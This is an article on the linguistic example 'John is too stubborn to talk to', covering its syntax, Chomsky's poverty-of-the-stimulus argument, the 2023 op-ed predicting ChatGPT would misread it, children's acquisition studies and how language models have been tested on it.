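# "John is too stubborn to talk to": the grammar example in Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's op-ed on ChatGPT

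## What the sentence means and how linguists used it before 2023

"John is too stubborn to talk to" is an example sentence from the study of English syntax that Noam Chomsky made familiar to linguists in the 1980s. Chomsky founded generative grammar, which tries to state explicitly how speakers form and interpret sentences. He used the example as evidence that people know more about their language than they could work out by generalising from sentences they have heard. "The False Promise of ChatGPT", which Chomsky published in The New York Times on 8 March 2023 with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull, brought the example to a wider public and said that machine-learning programs might well misread it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

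The sentence means that John is so stubborn that there is no point in other people talking to him. This is the addressee reading, because John is the person they would address. The mistake described in the op-ed is the talker reading, on which John is so stubborn that he will not talk to someone or other. English speakers immediately understand the sentence in the addressee sense, and most never notice that another reading is possible.

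### One missing name, two changes

The puzzle appears when we add a name to the end of the sentence. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking, and he refuses. "Talk" has no stated subject, so the hearer takes John as its understood subject.

If "Bill" is removed from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", the hearer has to supply the object of "to" as well as the subject of "talk". The understood object is John, and the understood subject changes from John to people in general. This change is odd because only the object was deleted.

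In "John ate", as in "John ate an apple", John is the eater, though what he ate is unspecified. If "John is too stubborn to talk to" followed the same pattern, John would be the one talking, to some unspecified person. Dropping the final "to" as well gives "John is too stubborn to talk", in which John is the talker again.

| Sentence | Who would talk | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| John is too stubborn to talk to Bill | John | Bill |
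| John is too stubborn to talk to | people in general | John |
| John is too stubborn to talk | John | left open |

Generative grammar already had a well-known pair like this. In "John is eager to please", John does the pleasing, and in "John is easy to please", other people please him. The adjectives differ in that pair, so a learner could store the difference in roles with the words "eager" and "easy". The "stubborn" sentences share the same adjective, so the change in roles must come from the structure that follows it.

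### The null-operator analysis

Chomsky's explanation relies on elements that have a place in the sentence but no sound. In the usual notation it looks like this:

> John(i) is too stubborn [Op(i) [PRO to talk to t(i)]]

The brackets enclose the infinitive clause. PRO is the silent subject of "to talk". The t, for "trace", marks the gap after the final "to", where the person being talked to would be named. Op is a null operator, a silent counterpart of words like "who", which starts in the gap and moves to the front of the clause. The small (i) is an index, and elements with the same index refer to the same person.

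Leacock (1990), in *Lexically based parsing with application to infinitival control constructions in English*, retraces Chomsky's argument for the silent operator in his book *Knowledge of Language* (1986). English speakers can say "the man who I saw" or "the man I saw", with no change of meaning. Chomsky takes the shorter phrase to contain a silent counterpart of "who", which links the gap after "saw" to "the man". He then adds a requirement called strong binding, under which the gap must get either a range of possible referents from its operator, as it does from "who" in a question, or a definite value from a noun phrase that binds it. Because a silent operator has no content of its own, the value has to come from outside the clause. In the "stubborn" sentence the only candidate is John, so he is the addressee.

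Because the gap refers to John, the talker must be someone else. PRO can take its reference from a nearby noun phrase, as it does from John in "to talk to Bill", or it can stand for people in general. If it referred to John here, the subject of the clause would bind the gap. Chomsky's binding principles rule this out, because nothing in an argument position, such as a subject, may bind a gap of this kind from inside the operator's domain. The same restriction keeps "Who did he talk to?" from meaning "Which man talked to himself?" PRO can therefore only mean people in general, which is why removing "Bill" changes both who talks and who is talked to.

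The construction also occurs without the word "stubborn". Leacock finds the same three properties (a gap in object position, an antecedent that fills it, and a silent subject with no antecedent) in "the man to see is in the office", "John is easy to talk to" and "Mary is pretty to look at".

Linguists have disagreed about how to analyze the sentence's structure. Chomsky contrasted it with "John is illegal to talk to", which he judged ungrammatical. He claimed that the two have the same surface structure and must therefore differ at an underlying level, from which movement derives the surface form. His evidence was that "illegal" can take an empty "it" as its subject, as in "It is illegal to talk to John", but "too stubborn" cannot, so "It is too stubborn to talk to John" is ungrammatical with an empty "it". He concluded that the subject position has no role of its own with "illegal", so John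 could have moved there from the end of the sentence, whereas with "stubborn" John must have been the subject all along.

Leacock accepts the silent operator but not the movement. She points out that the principle Chomsky uses to exclude the "illegal" sentence would also exclude "John is easy to talk to", which is grammatical. In her view the contrast comes from the properties of individual words. "Stubborn" does not take an infinitive by itself, as the unacceptable "John is stubborn to die" shows, so something else in the phrase must license the clause. Lasnik and Fiengo had also avoided movement in 1974 by using a rule that deleted the object. Leacock's objection to Chomsky's derivation looks sound, but it concerns how a grammar should produce the addressee reading, which all of these linguists accept.

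### Why "eat" can do without an object and "to" cannot

Some English verbs, such as "eat", have an optional object, so "John ate" is a complete sentence. "John talked to" is incomplete because the preposition "to" needs an object. A speaker who wants to leave the addressee unspecified has to drop "to" as well and say "John talked".

This explains why "The lamb is too hot to eat" is ambiguous. In one structure, a silent operator links a gap after "eat" to the lamb, so the lamb is the food. In the other, "eat" has no object, so there is no gap or operator, and PRO refers to the lamb, which is too hot to eat anything. "John is too stubborn to talk to" lacks this second structure because the final "to" needs an object, which must be recovered from elsewhere. Since John is that object, he cannot also be the subject of "talk to".

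### The argument against analogy in 1986

In the opening chapter of *Knowledge of Language*, Chomsky compares the "stubborn" pair with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". He imagines a learner who follows a simple inductive rule that a missing object means "something or other". The rule works for "John ate", but it wrongly makes John the one who talks in "John is too stubborn to talk to". He argues that speakers still understand the sentence correctly, without training or anything in what they have heard that settles its meaning. The 2023 op-ed repeats this argument in shorter form.

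As it stands, the argument rules out only one analogy, and a rather poor one. A learner who tracked which words can appear without an object would know that "eat" can and "to" cannot, and so would not extend the pattern from one to the other. That learner might instead start from "This box is too heavy to lift", where the box is what people would lift, and easily conclude that John is the person people would talk to.

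Chomsky's longer variants are harder to explain that way. In "John is too stubborn to expect anyone to talk to Bill", John is the one who does not expect it. Without "Bill", the sentence means that John is so stubborn that one would not expect anyone to talk to him. The roles flip as before, but the missing object is now one clause further down, so the pattern cannot be a fixed formula running from "too" to the next verb. Chomsky also removes "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to Bill", and judges that speakers can give the result no interpretation at all. Both analogies therefore fail, since the sentence should mean that John will not visit anyone who talked to somebody or other if it works like "John ate", or that people will not visit anyone who talked to John if it works like the shorter "stubborn" sentence.

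The null-operator analysis predicts that the second variant will fail. In the first variant, the operator moves out of an infinitive, as "who" does in "Who did you expect Mary to talk to?" In the second, it would have to move out of a relative clause, which question words cannot do either, so "Who did you visit a man who talked to?" is ungrammatical. A defender of analogy could reply that the learner has extended a pattern from questions. But that learner would have to treat a sentence with no question word as if it contained one, which is very close to what Chomsky says speakers know.

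Chomsky's more general complaint was that nobody had explained how analogy works. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture he gave in Madrid in April 1986, he recalled that linguists had conventionally said people form and understand new sentences by analogy with familiar ones. He called this explanation empty without an account of analogy. The "stubborn" examples show why he wanted one. Any sentence resembles many others, which suggest different meanings for it, so a theory of learning has to explain which resemblance counts.

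### Poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued from facts of this kind that if speakers agree on what the sentence means, and what they heard while growing up did not settle it, then part of that knowledge must come from the learners themselves. According to Pullum and Scholz (2002), the name for this reasoning, "the argument from poverty of the stimulus", first appeared in the linguistics literature in a 1980 work by Chomsky. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, sum it up as the claim that experience "far underdetermines" our knowledge, so biological endowment accounts for much of it.

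Chomsky also called the question Plato's problem, after the dialogue in which Socrates shows that a slave boy knows some geometry despite having no training in it. One of Chomsky's favourite examples was silent elements, because, as he said in Madrid, a person gets no direct evidence about the position and properties of things that have no physical form. He made the same argument with pronouns, which are audible. In an interview on chomsky.info, he observes that "him" cannot refer to John in "John believes him to be intelligent", and says it is hard even to imagine a training procedure that would teach a child this.

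King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, sets out the argument in the form that Pullum and Scholz gave it:

1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with innate help.
2. A child who learned from data alone could never learn anything for which crucial evidence was missing.
3. Children do learn such things.
4. So they do not learn from data alone, and have innate help.

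Critics have attacked the third step because it can be tested by counting examples. They mostly counted another construction, yes-no questions such as "Is the man who is tall happy?", where the child has to pick the right "is" to put first. As King reports, Pullum and Scholz used back issues of The Wall Street Journal to estimate that a child hears about 7,500 relevant examples in three years, or roughly seven a day. Sampson, who searched a British corpus that includes conversation between parents and children, put the figure at about one every ten days. Other researchers then built statistical models that could learn the pattern from so few examples.

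Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, defended the argument in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011). According to King, they replied that the yes-no question had only ever been an illustration for a general audience, and that children still could not learn deeper properties of syntax from the speech they hear.

Those counts do not apply to the "stubborn" sentences, and the argument from missing evidence is probably stronger for some of these sentences than for others. Children presumably hear plenty of phrases like "too hot to eat" and "too heavy to lift", so the short sentence is a weak example of missing evidence. The variant with the relative clause is a much better one. Nobody says it, so children have no occasion to hear that it is wrong, and its absence does not show them that it is, because many perfectly good English sentences also go unsaid. Even for this variant,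 moving from "no direct evidence" to "innate" requires the further premise that no general way of learning could use the sentences children do hear to reach the right judgment about the ones they don't.

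## The prediction in the March 2023 op-ed

Chomsky signed the op-ed as a professor of linguistics at MIT and the University of Arizona, and Roberts as a professor of linguistics at Cambridge. Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at Oceanit, a Honolulu technology company, according to a notice the company posted the same day (Oceanit, 2023). In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argue that machine learning rests on "a fundamentally flawed conception of language and knowledge". They say that programs like ChatGPT search huge amounts of data for patterns and produce statistically likely output, whereas people work from little information and look for explanations. In their example of a dropped apple, "The apple falls" is a description and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction, but an explanation adds that any such object would fall,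 because of gravity. They grant that the programs can help with computer code or suggest rhymes for light verse, but deny that the programs can explain anything or reason about right and wrong.

### The passage on the sentence

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull use the grammar example to support their point about explanation. Before giving it, they argue that people have a universal grammar, an inborn limit on the kinds of language they can learn. They write that programs like ChatGPT have no such limit and "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", a claim that other researchers have since tested. They extend this to beliefs, since a program can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. They conclude that the programs' predictions will always be "superficial and dubious" because the programs "trade merely in probabilities that change over time".

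Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull write that because these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", they "may well predict, incorrectly" that John is the one who would do the talking in "John is too stubborn to talk to". They suggest that the cause is the analogy with "John ate" from Chomsky's 1986 book. They conclude that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".

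In 1986 Chomsky used an imaginary learner who made this mistake to show what children do not do. In 2023 he and his co-authors replaced that learner with real programs, making a prediction that anyone with a ChatGPT account could check.

The predicted error doesn't follow just from the claim that a program can learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. English is a possible language, so such a program should be able to learn it, including this sentence. The prediction also depends on the poverty of the stimulus. A learner with no limits could find many rules that fit the sentences it has met, some of which would give the talker reading, and it would have no reason to prefer the right one. This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how far a large body of text leaves the choice of rule open. The remark about probabilities adds little, because a program could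 give the addressee reading a probability of 99 per cent.

### A forecast and two claims about what programs cannot do

The passage mixes a forecast about behaviour with a claim about explanation and a claim about learning. Any of the three could be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull predict that programs may well choose the talker reading. The evidence against this would be a program that consistently gives the addressee reading, with unfamiliar names and adjectives as well as in the published sentence, and makes John the talker again when "Bill" is restored. One correct answer would not refute a prediction hedged with "may well", and one wrong answer would hardly confirm it. Even with the hedge, the example was badly chosen if programs of this kind, including later and larger ones, rarely make the mistake, because the op-ed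 describes their defects as "ineradicable".

The claim about explanation is less clear. If explaining a rule means stating it, then a program that states the rule correctly and works out its consequences for new sentences would be evidence against the claim. A fluent paragraph about null operators would be weak evidence, since that analysis has been in print for decades and a program could repeat it. An invented language whose rules appear in no textbook would make a better test. But Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull may require more of an explanation. They write that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws", and someone who holds that view could dismiss even a correct and original explanation as a prediction of what an explanation would look like. Then no answer from a program could count against the claim, and the evidence would have to come from studying how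 the program arrives at its answers.

Evidence about learning would come from a system with no built-in grammar that picks up the pattern from text, preferably including harder variants such as "John is too stubborn to expect anyone to talk to". The op-ed's reference to "big data" makes its claim bolder than the one from 1986. Chomsky asked then what a child could learn from the speech around it, which is a tiny amount compared with the "hundreds of terabytes" the op-ed mentions. A program that learned the construction from all that text would refute the claim about big data but not the claim about children.

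Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull presented the misreading of the sentence as a symptom of a missing explanation. Strictly, they say only that the correct *explanations* cannot be learned from data, so a defender could argue that a program might learn to read the sentence correctly without learning why it means what it does. This is a fair reading of their words, but it means the example serves no purpose in their argument.

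### Following a rule without being able to explain it

Chomsky and colleagues use "because" to connect their claim about explanation to their forecast, but the connection plainly fails for people. Almost no English speaker can say why removing "Bill" changes who does the talking, yet speakers understand the sentence correctly. Linguists who disagree about its structure, as Chomsky and Leacock do, have no trouble understanding it either. Chomsky and colleagues make the same point a few paragraphs earlier, when they write that a child builds a grammar "unconsciously", while linguists construct an explicit version "consciously and laboriously". If children can follow rules they cannot state, a program's inability to state a rule is no reason to expect it to break the rule.

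Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull could answer that they were using "explain" loosely, to mean having the rule in some internal form. On their view, a child has the rule in that form, but a program that only records which words occur together does not. The inference would then be good, because a system without the rule would get new sentences right only by luck or by some imperfect substitute. But whether a trained network acquires anything like the rule is the point in dispute, and they offer no evidence about it.

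Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull could easily have tested their prediction on ChatGPT. The op-ed includes a conversation in which Watumull asked it five questions, starting with whether it would be moral to terraform Mars and ending with whether its moral indifference was itself immoral. They treat the replies as evidence that the program will not take a stand on anything. The op-ed includes no such conversation about the John sentence. They may have tried the sentence and left out the result, but the wording "may well predict" suggests that they had not.

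### Would a next-word predictor make the "John ate" analogy?

The op-ed describes a program that finds one resemblance between two pairs of sentences and generalizes from it. A large language model does not have to rely on a single comparison. Its training covers an enormous number of sentences and adjusts the network to reduce its errors in predicting the next word. The "John ate" pattern competes with every other pattern that improves the predictions.

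The analogy also fails for any learner that tracks which words can go without an object, and ordinary text gives a next-word predictor good reason to track this. A full stop often follows "John ate". It hardly ever follows "John talked to", where the next word nearly always begins a noun phrase. When "talk to" does end a sentence, an earlier phrase usually supplies the missing person:

- Who did you talk to?
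- She needs someone to talk to.
- He is easy to talk to.

A program that treated "to" like "ate" would repeatedly predict that sentences end where they continue, and training would reduce that error.

A program could learn where "talk to" can end a sentence without learning that John is the person addressed. The text that follows also gives evidence about who is addressed, though less directly. After "John is too stubborn to talk to", a writer might go on "so we've given up trying", and a program that treated John as the talker would be slightly worse at predicting such continuations. Whether this evidence is enough, for a construction that is not very common, depends on the network and the amount of text, and nobody could have settled it either way without testing.

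The op-ed does not mention a more plausible route to the error. The phrase "too stubborn to" is typically followed by something the person refuses to do, such as "admit it" or "ask for help". A program that relied heavily on this association would interpret the sentence to mean that John refuses to talk. People have a related tendency. Becker's *Innate Mechanisms for Acquiring Syntactic Displacement* reports experiments on sentences with infinitives, in which adults and children tended to interpret a living subject as in "John is eager to please" and a lifeless one as in "John is easy to please". The forecast was therefore a reasonable guess about a weak program, even though the op-ed gave a poor reason for it.

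### How quickly children learn sentences of this kind

Children make much the same mistake, which complicates the op-ed's contrast between children and ChatGPT. According to the op-ed, a young child develops a grammar "speedily from minuscule data". The best-known evidence on how long children take to learn one relevant part of English comes from Carol Chomsky, a linguist who studied children's language and was married to Noam Chomsky. Her 1969 book covered four constructions, including the pair "John is eager to see" and "John is easy to see". According to *A Review of "The Acquisition of Syntax in Children from 5 to 10"* (Clark, 1970), she tested five groups of eight children over the age of five, and only the older ones correctly understood the more complex structures.

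For the "easy to see" sentences, she showed each child a blindfolded doll and asked whether it was easy or hard to see. TESL Ontario's *Learning the "tough" constructions*, an article for teachers of English as a second language, reports that some children said the doll was easy to see and, when she asked them to make it hard to see, put it under the table. Many others said it was hard to see and, when she asked them to make it easy to see, took off the blindfold. These children thought the question was about what the doll could see.

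Later work found the same error without the doll. Anderson (2002), in *The Acquisition of Tough-Movement in English*, summarises a widely accepted account by the psychologist Richard Cromer, who in 1970 divided children's progress into stages. At the earliest stage, a child takes "A giraffe is hard to kiss" to mean that the giraffe finds it hard to kiss someone. The op-ed predicts a very similar mistake for machines. Both readings make the subject the doer and the missing object an unspecified person, even though "kiss", unlike "eat", normally needs an object. Chomsky and his co-authors credit these same children with an inborn grammar, so the mistake alone would not show that a program lacked what a child has. TESL Ontario notes that even advanced adult learners of English can misread such sentences.

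Researchers disagree about when children stop making the error. In *Interaction of visual information, verbal information, and linguistic competence*, Perry and Shwedel (1979) read Carol Chomsky as finding that children master "John is easy to see" only after the age of eight. They suspected that what the children were looking at, a blindfolded doll, had misled them. They repeated her procedure exactly, then ran a version that controlled for the visual bias, and concluded that children could interpret the sentence by 67 months on average, or about five and a half years. Becker found some understanding as early as four, but accepts that children's knowledge becomes fully adult-like only later. "Speedily" may be fair for grammar as a whole, but children seem to need several years of hearing English to learn this part of it.

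Nativists, who hold that part of our knowledge of language is innate, have offered two explanations for late mastery. Becker, following the linguist Eric Lenneberg, argues that a biological account should lead us to expect gradual development, since biological structures typically mature on a timetable. Anderson proposes that children at the middle stage have their own grammar rather than applying adult grammar unreliably. That grammar permits both readings, including one that earlier forms of English allowed, so their knowledge is "different rather than deficient". These explanations make late mastery compatible with innate grammar, but speed is then no longer much of an argument for innateness, since the theory can accommodate slow learning just as well.

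Becker points out in *The Acquisition of Syntactic Structure* that Carol Chomsky's experiments showed what children know and when, but left open how they learn it. Becker's answer starts from the fact that a rock can be easy to lift but cannot be eager to lift anything. A child who expects subjects to be living things that act can take a lifeless subject as a sign that the sentence has a different structure. When children in Becker's experiments heard "The apple is daxy to draw", they took the invented word "daxy" to mean something like "easy" or "hard", not "eager". Becker regards the expectation about subjects as innate, but the child still needs evidence from speech to work out the right structure.

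All of this concerns "easy" and "hard" and may not apply to "too stubborn". In *Tough constructions in the context of English infinitives*, Brillman finds close parallels between the two constructions but argues that the infinitive clause after "too" has a larger structure. The doll sentence also gives a child less help than Chomsky's because "see", unlike "talk to", can be used without an object.

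Hénot-Mortier, Stacey and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of adjective-infinitive constructions in acquisition*, tested sentences with "too" and "enough" by asking children to repeat what a cartoon cat had said. The method assumes that children have trouble repeating a structure they have not yet acquired. Four-year-olds struggled with the task and seven-year-olds could repeat even ungrammatical sentences, so the researchers analyzed 45 children aged five and six. These children repeated sentences like "Joseph is too slow to follow Lisa" almost as well as grammatical control sentences. Sentences like "Lisa is too fast for Joseph to follow" have the gap in object position, as Chomsky's example does, and the children repeated these only about as well as ungrammatical ones. They still got most sentences of every type right. Because the test measured repetition, and "for Joseph" states who would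 do the following, the results do not show who a five-year-old would think is doing the talking in "John is too stubborn to talk to".

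## How GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later models read the sentence

A user of the discussion site MetaFilter put the sentence to ChatGPT on 8 March 2023, the day the op-ed appeared. In the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"*, 37 minutes after it opened, justkevin quoted the op-ed's prediction, remarked that it was easy to check, and posted the result. Asked what the phrase "John is too stubborn to talk to" means, ChatGPT answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that his stubbornness makes it "difficult or impossible to communicate with John".

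ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5. Its maker, OpenAI, released the stronger GPT-4 on 14 March, six days after the op-ed.

The answer is close to the meaning that Chomsky and colleagues gave as correct, that John is "too stubborn to be reasoned with". If John won't listen, someone else is presumably talking, so the addressee reading is the natural one. But a John who refused to speak to anyone would also be impossible to communicate with, and ChatGPT never said who would be talking to whom. Also, "unwilling to listen or change his opinions" is more or less what "stubborn" means, so a program could have produced much of the answer from that one word. ChatGPT probably passed, but the question was too loose for a clear result.

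### Failures on a more direct question

In an online discussion of the op-ed, another early tester asked ChatGPT who is talking, and to whom, in "Sam is too sick to talk to". ChatGPT replied that neither was clear. It then said that someone wanted to talk to Sam but Sam was too ill for a conversation, which is nearly the addressee reading. It added that the sentence might simply mean that Sam was too sick to talk to anyone, which is the talker reading.

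That reply was partly right. The sentence doesn't specify who would talk to Sam, so a careful English speaker might also call that unclear. But the person being talked to has to be Sam, and ChatGPT missed this.

The same tester reported trying sentences like these:

- Sam is too stubborn to talk.
- Sam is too stubborn to talk to Sandy.
- Sam is too stubborn to talk to.

ChatGPT usually got the first two right. On the third, it either named Sam as the talker, the error predicted in the op-ed, or said it couldn't tell. A program that always picked the subject of the sentence as the talker would also get the first two right and the third wrong, so the two successes are weak evidence that ChatGPT parsed the structure.

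The tester gave no counts and said this was not a comprehensive study. We also can't tell why these results were worse than justkevin's, because the name and the question were different, as was the adjective in the "sick" sentence. Illness often stops people talking, which may have made the model more likely to treat the sick person as the one who would talk. Still, the record for GPT-3.5 is mixed, and the claim that ChatGPT refuted the prediction within the hour leaves out the failures.

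### What Piantadosi reported, and the gap after GPT-3.5

The claim that language models read the sentence correctly soon reached the academic literature. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Steven Piantadosi (2024) writes that "current models actually get correct" several of the op-ed's examples, including this one, as people had "quickly pointed out online". He doesn't name the models or print an answer. He does print several other ChatGPT responses in full, using only the first response to each question he asked in early 2023 so that he couldn't choose the best of several attempts. For the John sentence he relies on what others had found, so his statement adds little to tests like justkevin's.

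There seems to be no published transcript of GPT-4, or of any model from 2025 or 2026, answering a question about the sentence. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of sentence. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella and colleagues, 2023) reported poor results on these from a system that OpenAI has long since replaced. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) describes a re-test in which a newer OpenAI model, o1-mini, made no errors. It would be very surprising if today's models misread seven common English words, but this is only an expectation.

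### How much one answer can show

In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mostly sided with Chomsky against his critics, but he faulted both sides for relying on anecdotes. He wrote that ChatGPT is "wildly stochastic and unreliable", so "single examples prove little". A stochastic system makes some of its choices at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Marcus was discussing the op-ed's falling apple and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski's examples in reply, but his point also applies to the John sentence, where neither a single failure nor a single success proves much.

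One correct answer is strong evidence only against the idea that a program always, or nearly always, chooses the talker reading. Suppose a program gives the addressee reading nine times in ten. If we ask once, the chance of seeing no error is 90 per cent. If we ask 40 times, and the answers are independent, the chance falls to 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. Even a program that guessed at random between the two readings would answer a single question correctly half the time.

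ChatGPT did vary in this way on other grammatical questions. In *Is Chat-GPT a grammatically competent informant?* (2023), the linguist Hubert Haider asked it about "Who did you say that saw Elvis last night?", which many English speakers find odd. It first called the sentence correct. When he asked again later in the same session, it apologized and called the sentence incorrect.

Earlier conversation can affect the answer too. Sandiway Fong put "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" to Bard and ChatGPT in his lecture slides *Generative AI and Language Understanding*, which date from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. He found it "a bit suspicious" that one answer cited the first sentence of the pair, and he included a test with no prior context. The slides show individual answers but no scores. His general warnings include repeated questions that get different answers,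 chat history, and small changes of wording.

### Wording the question

An answer to "What does this sentence mean?" can paraphrase the part about stubbornness and sound right without saying who would talk to whom. Answering "Who would be doing the talking?" requires a choice between John and other people. The word "would" matters because someone asked who *is* talking might reasonably answer that nobody is.

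A yes-no question is riskier because models may favor one answer. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to say "Yes" to questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" A program with that tendency would get "Would John be doing the talking?" wrong and "Would other people be talking to John?" right, without understanding the sentence any better in the second case. A tester who wants yes-no answers therefore has to ask both questions.

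The tester also has to decide beforehand how to score an answer like "it is unclear", and that choice can change the result a good deal. The 2025 re-test of Dentella and colleagues' work argues that the original design and scoring overrated people and underrated the models. When people in the re-test could not easily reread the sentences, their accuracy fell to 73 per cent, below GPT-4's 81 per cent.

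### Contamination

Linguists had been printing the sentence with its correct reading since the 1980s, so a model trained on their books and papers could have learned what the sentence means without learning anything about the construction. Researchers call it contamination when a test item or its answer appears in the training text. The model behind ChatGPT could not have learned from an op-ed published that same day, but later models could have. Their training text may also have included the replies to the op-ed, such as justkevin's transcript. For a model trained in 2026, a correct answer to the original sentence is very weak evidence of grammatical ability.

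Piantadosi ran into the same difficulty with a more famous example of Chomsky's, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". ChatGPT explained why linguists find the sentence interesting, but he thought the explanation was mostly regurgitated, so he asked for ten more sentences like it. ChatGPT produced "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and others with the same structure, though some, such as one about black kangaroos hopping, were unusual rather than meaningless. He learned more from the new sentences than from the explanation, because ChatGPT was less likely to have memorized them.

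Changing "John" to "Sam" helps, but it keeps the memorable part, "too stubborn to talk to." The adjective and the verb have to change as well.

### What the BLiMP benchmark measures

The best-known controlled test of a similar construction is *BLiMP* (2019), which predates ChatGPT. Alex Warstadt and colleagues built it from 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable sentence that differ in a single respect. A model gets a point whenever it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so it doesn't have to answer any questions.

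Five of the sets deal with words that take an infinitive, and according to *More Room for Language* (2024) they cover "tough" adjectives, such as "easy" and "fun". The "tough versus raising" items contrast these with adjectives like "likely". "Julia is fun to talk to" is grammatical, but "Julia is likely to talk to" is not, because "likely" does not allow the missing object.

These items measure whether a model has learned which adjectives allow the gap, not whether it knows who talks to whom. A model could get every item right just by learning where a sentence can stop, and still take Julia to be the talker. The items also rely on a change of adjective, while the "stubborn" sentences keep the same one. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the neural models of 2019 appeared to have robust knowledge of control and raising, but that was a claim about acceptability and provides little evidence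 about the op-ed's forecast.

A model that scores below 100 per cent may be doing no worse than a person. When Warstadt and colleagues checked a sample of their pairs with people, a majority agreed with the official answer on 96.4 per cent of the pairs, but individual judgments matched it only 88.6 per cent of the time, according to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which describes a Romanian counterpart. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the sentences in the pairs, which a program generated from templates, for having little structural variety and often implausible meanings.

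### A better test

A better test would use minimal pairs but ask about roles. The choice of verb is harder than it looks. "Anna is too busy to visit her" and "Anna is too busy to visit" seem to make a good pair, but "visit" can do without an object, as "eat" can. The second sentence can therefore mean that Anna has no time to go visiting, and a model that said so would be right. Verbs with a final preposition, such as "argue with" or "rely on", avoid this problem. One set might look like this:

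| Sentence | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priya is too proud to argue with Tom | Who would be arguing with Tom? | Priya |
| Priya is too proud to argue with | Who would be arguing with whom? | Other people, with Priya |
| Priya is too proud to argue | Who would be arguing? | Priya |
| Priya is too proud to expect anyone to argue with | Who would be doing the expecting? | People in general |
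| Priya is too proud to visit anyone who argued with | What does this mean? | It has no acceptable reading |

The tester should give credit for the first two sentences only when the model gets both right. Otherwise a program that ignores the structure and always picks the subject would get half the credit. The tester should also ask each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

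The test sentences should include some invented adjectives. "Daxy" has no familiar meaning, so a model can rely only on structure to interpret "Priya is too daxy to argue with". Invented adjectives would also help explain the failure on "Sam is too sick to talk to". If the model interprets the "daxy" sentences correctly but gets the "sick" sentence wrong, the adjective's meaning is causing the error. If it fails on both, it probably hasn't learned the construction.

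A test needs to repeat each question many times and use many different sentences. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) is a useful guide to the first part. It uses 40 runs per language on questions about who did what to whom, and scores accuracy separately from stability, meaning how consistently a model gives the target answer when a question is repeated. But 40 answers about Priya would show only how a model treats that one sentence. Fifty sets with different names, adjectives and verbs, each containing five sentences and run 40 times, would give 10,000 short answers, which is a small job for a current model. People should answer the same questions under the same conditions, since the official readings come from linguists and ordinary speakers may not always agree with them.

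A tester who can see a model's probabilities can check its reading without asking questions. After "Priya is too proud to argue with", a model with the addressee reading should assign a higher probability to "so we have stopped trying" than to "so she has stopped trying". The difference should shrink or reverse after "Priya is too proud to argue with Tom". The comparison between the two contexts matters more than either result alone, because a model may assign "we" a higher probability than "she" whatever the reading.

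The last two sentences in the table are the most informative for current models, which probably handle the short ones correctly. Marcus recommends looking at errors and at tests of generalization. His example is Minerva, a language model that managed two-digit arithmetic but failed at four-digit multiplication. He inferred that it was matching stored examples and had not understood multiplication. A model that read "too proud to argue with" correctly but confused the roles when "expect anyone" came in between might also be matching stored examples. A model that confidently explained what the final sentence meant would be making the opposite mistake, extending the pattern further than English speakers do.

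## The dispute over what a correct answer shows, 2023 to 2026

Chomsky's explanation of the John sentence requires a silent operator, a silent subject and rules about what may bind a gap, and he holds that children are born with such rules. Piantadosi thinks a language model's correct reading of the sentence matters because programmers did not build in binding principles, the empty category principle (which limits where gaps can occur) or the other innate principles that linguists had called necessary. The models learned to predict text, and they still handle the constructions.

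Piantadosi concludes that large language models "essentially lay this issue to rest", meaning the dispute over poverty of the stimulus. His argument works well against linguists who claimed to have proved that nobody could learn a language without innate constraints. He says his own undergraduate syntax textbook contains such a proof. A single working counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. If a program with no built-in grammar reliably interprets the John sentence and its longer variants correctly, then text contains enough information to learn that interpretation.

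Piantadosi also makes a stronger claim, that trained models are themselves theories of language. He compares training to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes one equation to cover both:

> F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, the physicist has found the inverse-square law. A language model has billions of parameters, and Piantadosi says that training searches a huge space of possible theories for one that predicts text well. He thinks the trained parameters contain that theory, though it is hard to read off from them. For the John sentence, the theory would have to include something that makes John the person being talked to, but it probably wouldn't include anything that looks like a null operator.

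Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that the physicist already had two hypotheses and used the data only to choose between them, whereas nobody can state the hypothesis that a language model has arrived at through training. They compare the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets very well by adding circles to circles, but wrongly put the Earth at the centre. On this view, a model could interpret every "too stubborn" sentence correctly, and we would still not know why removing "Bill" makes John the person being talked to.

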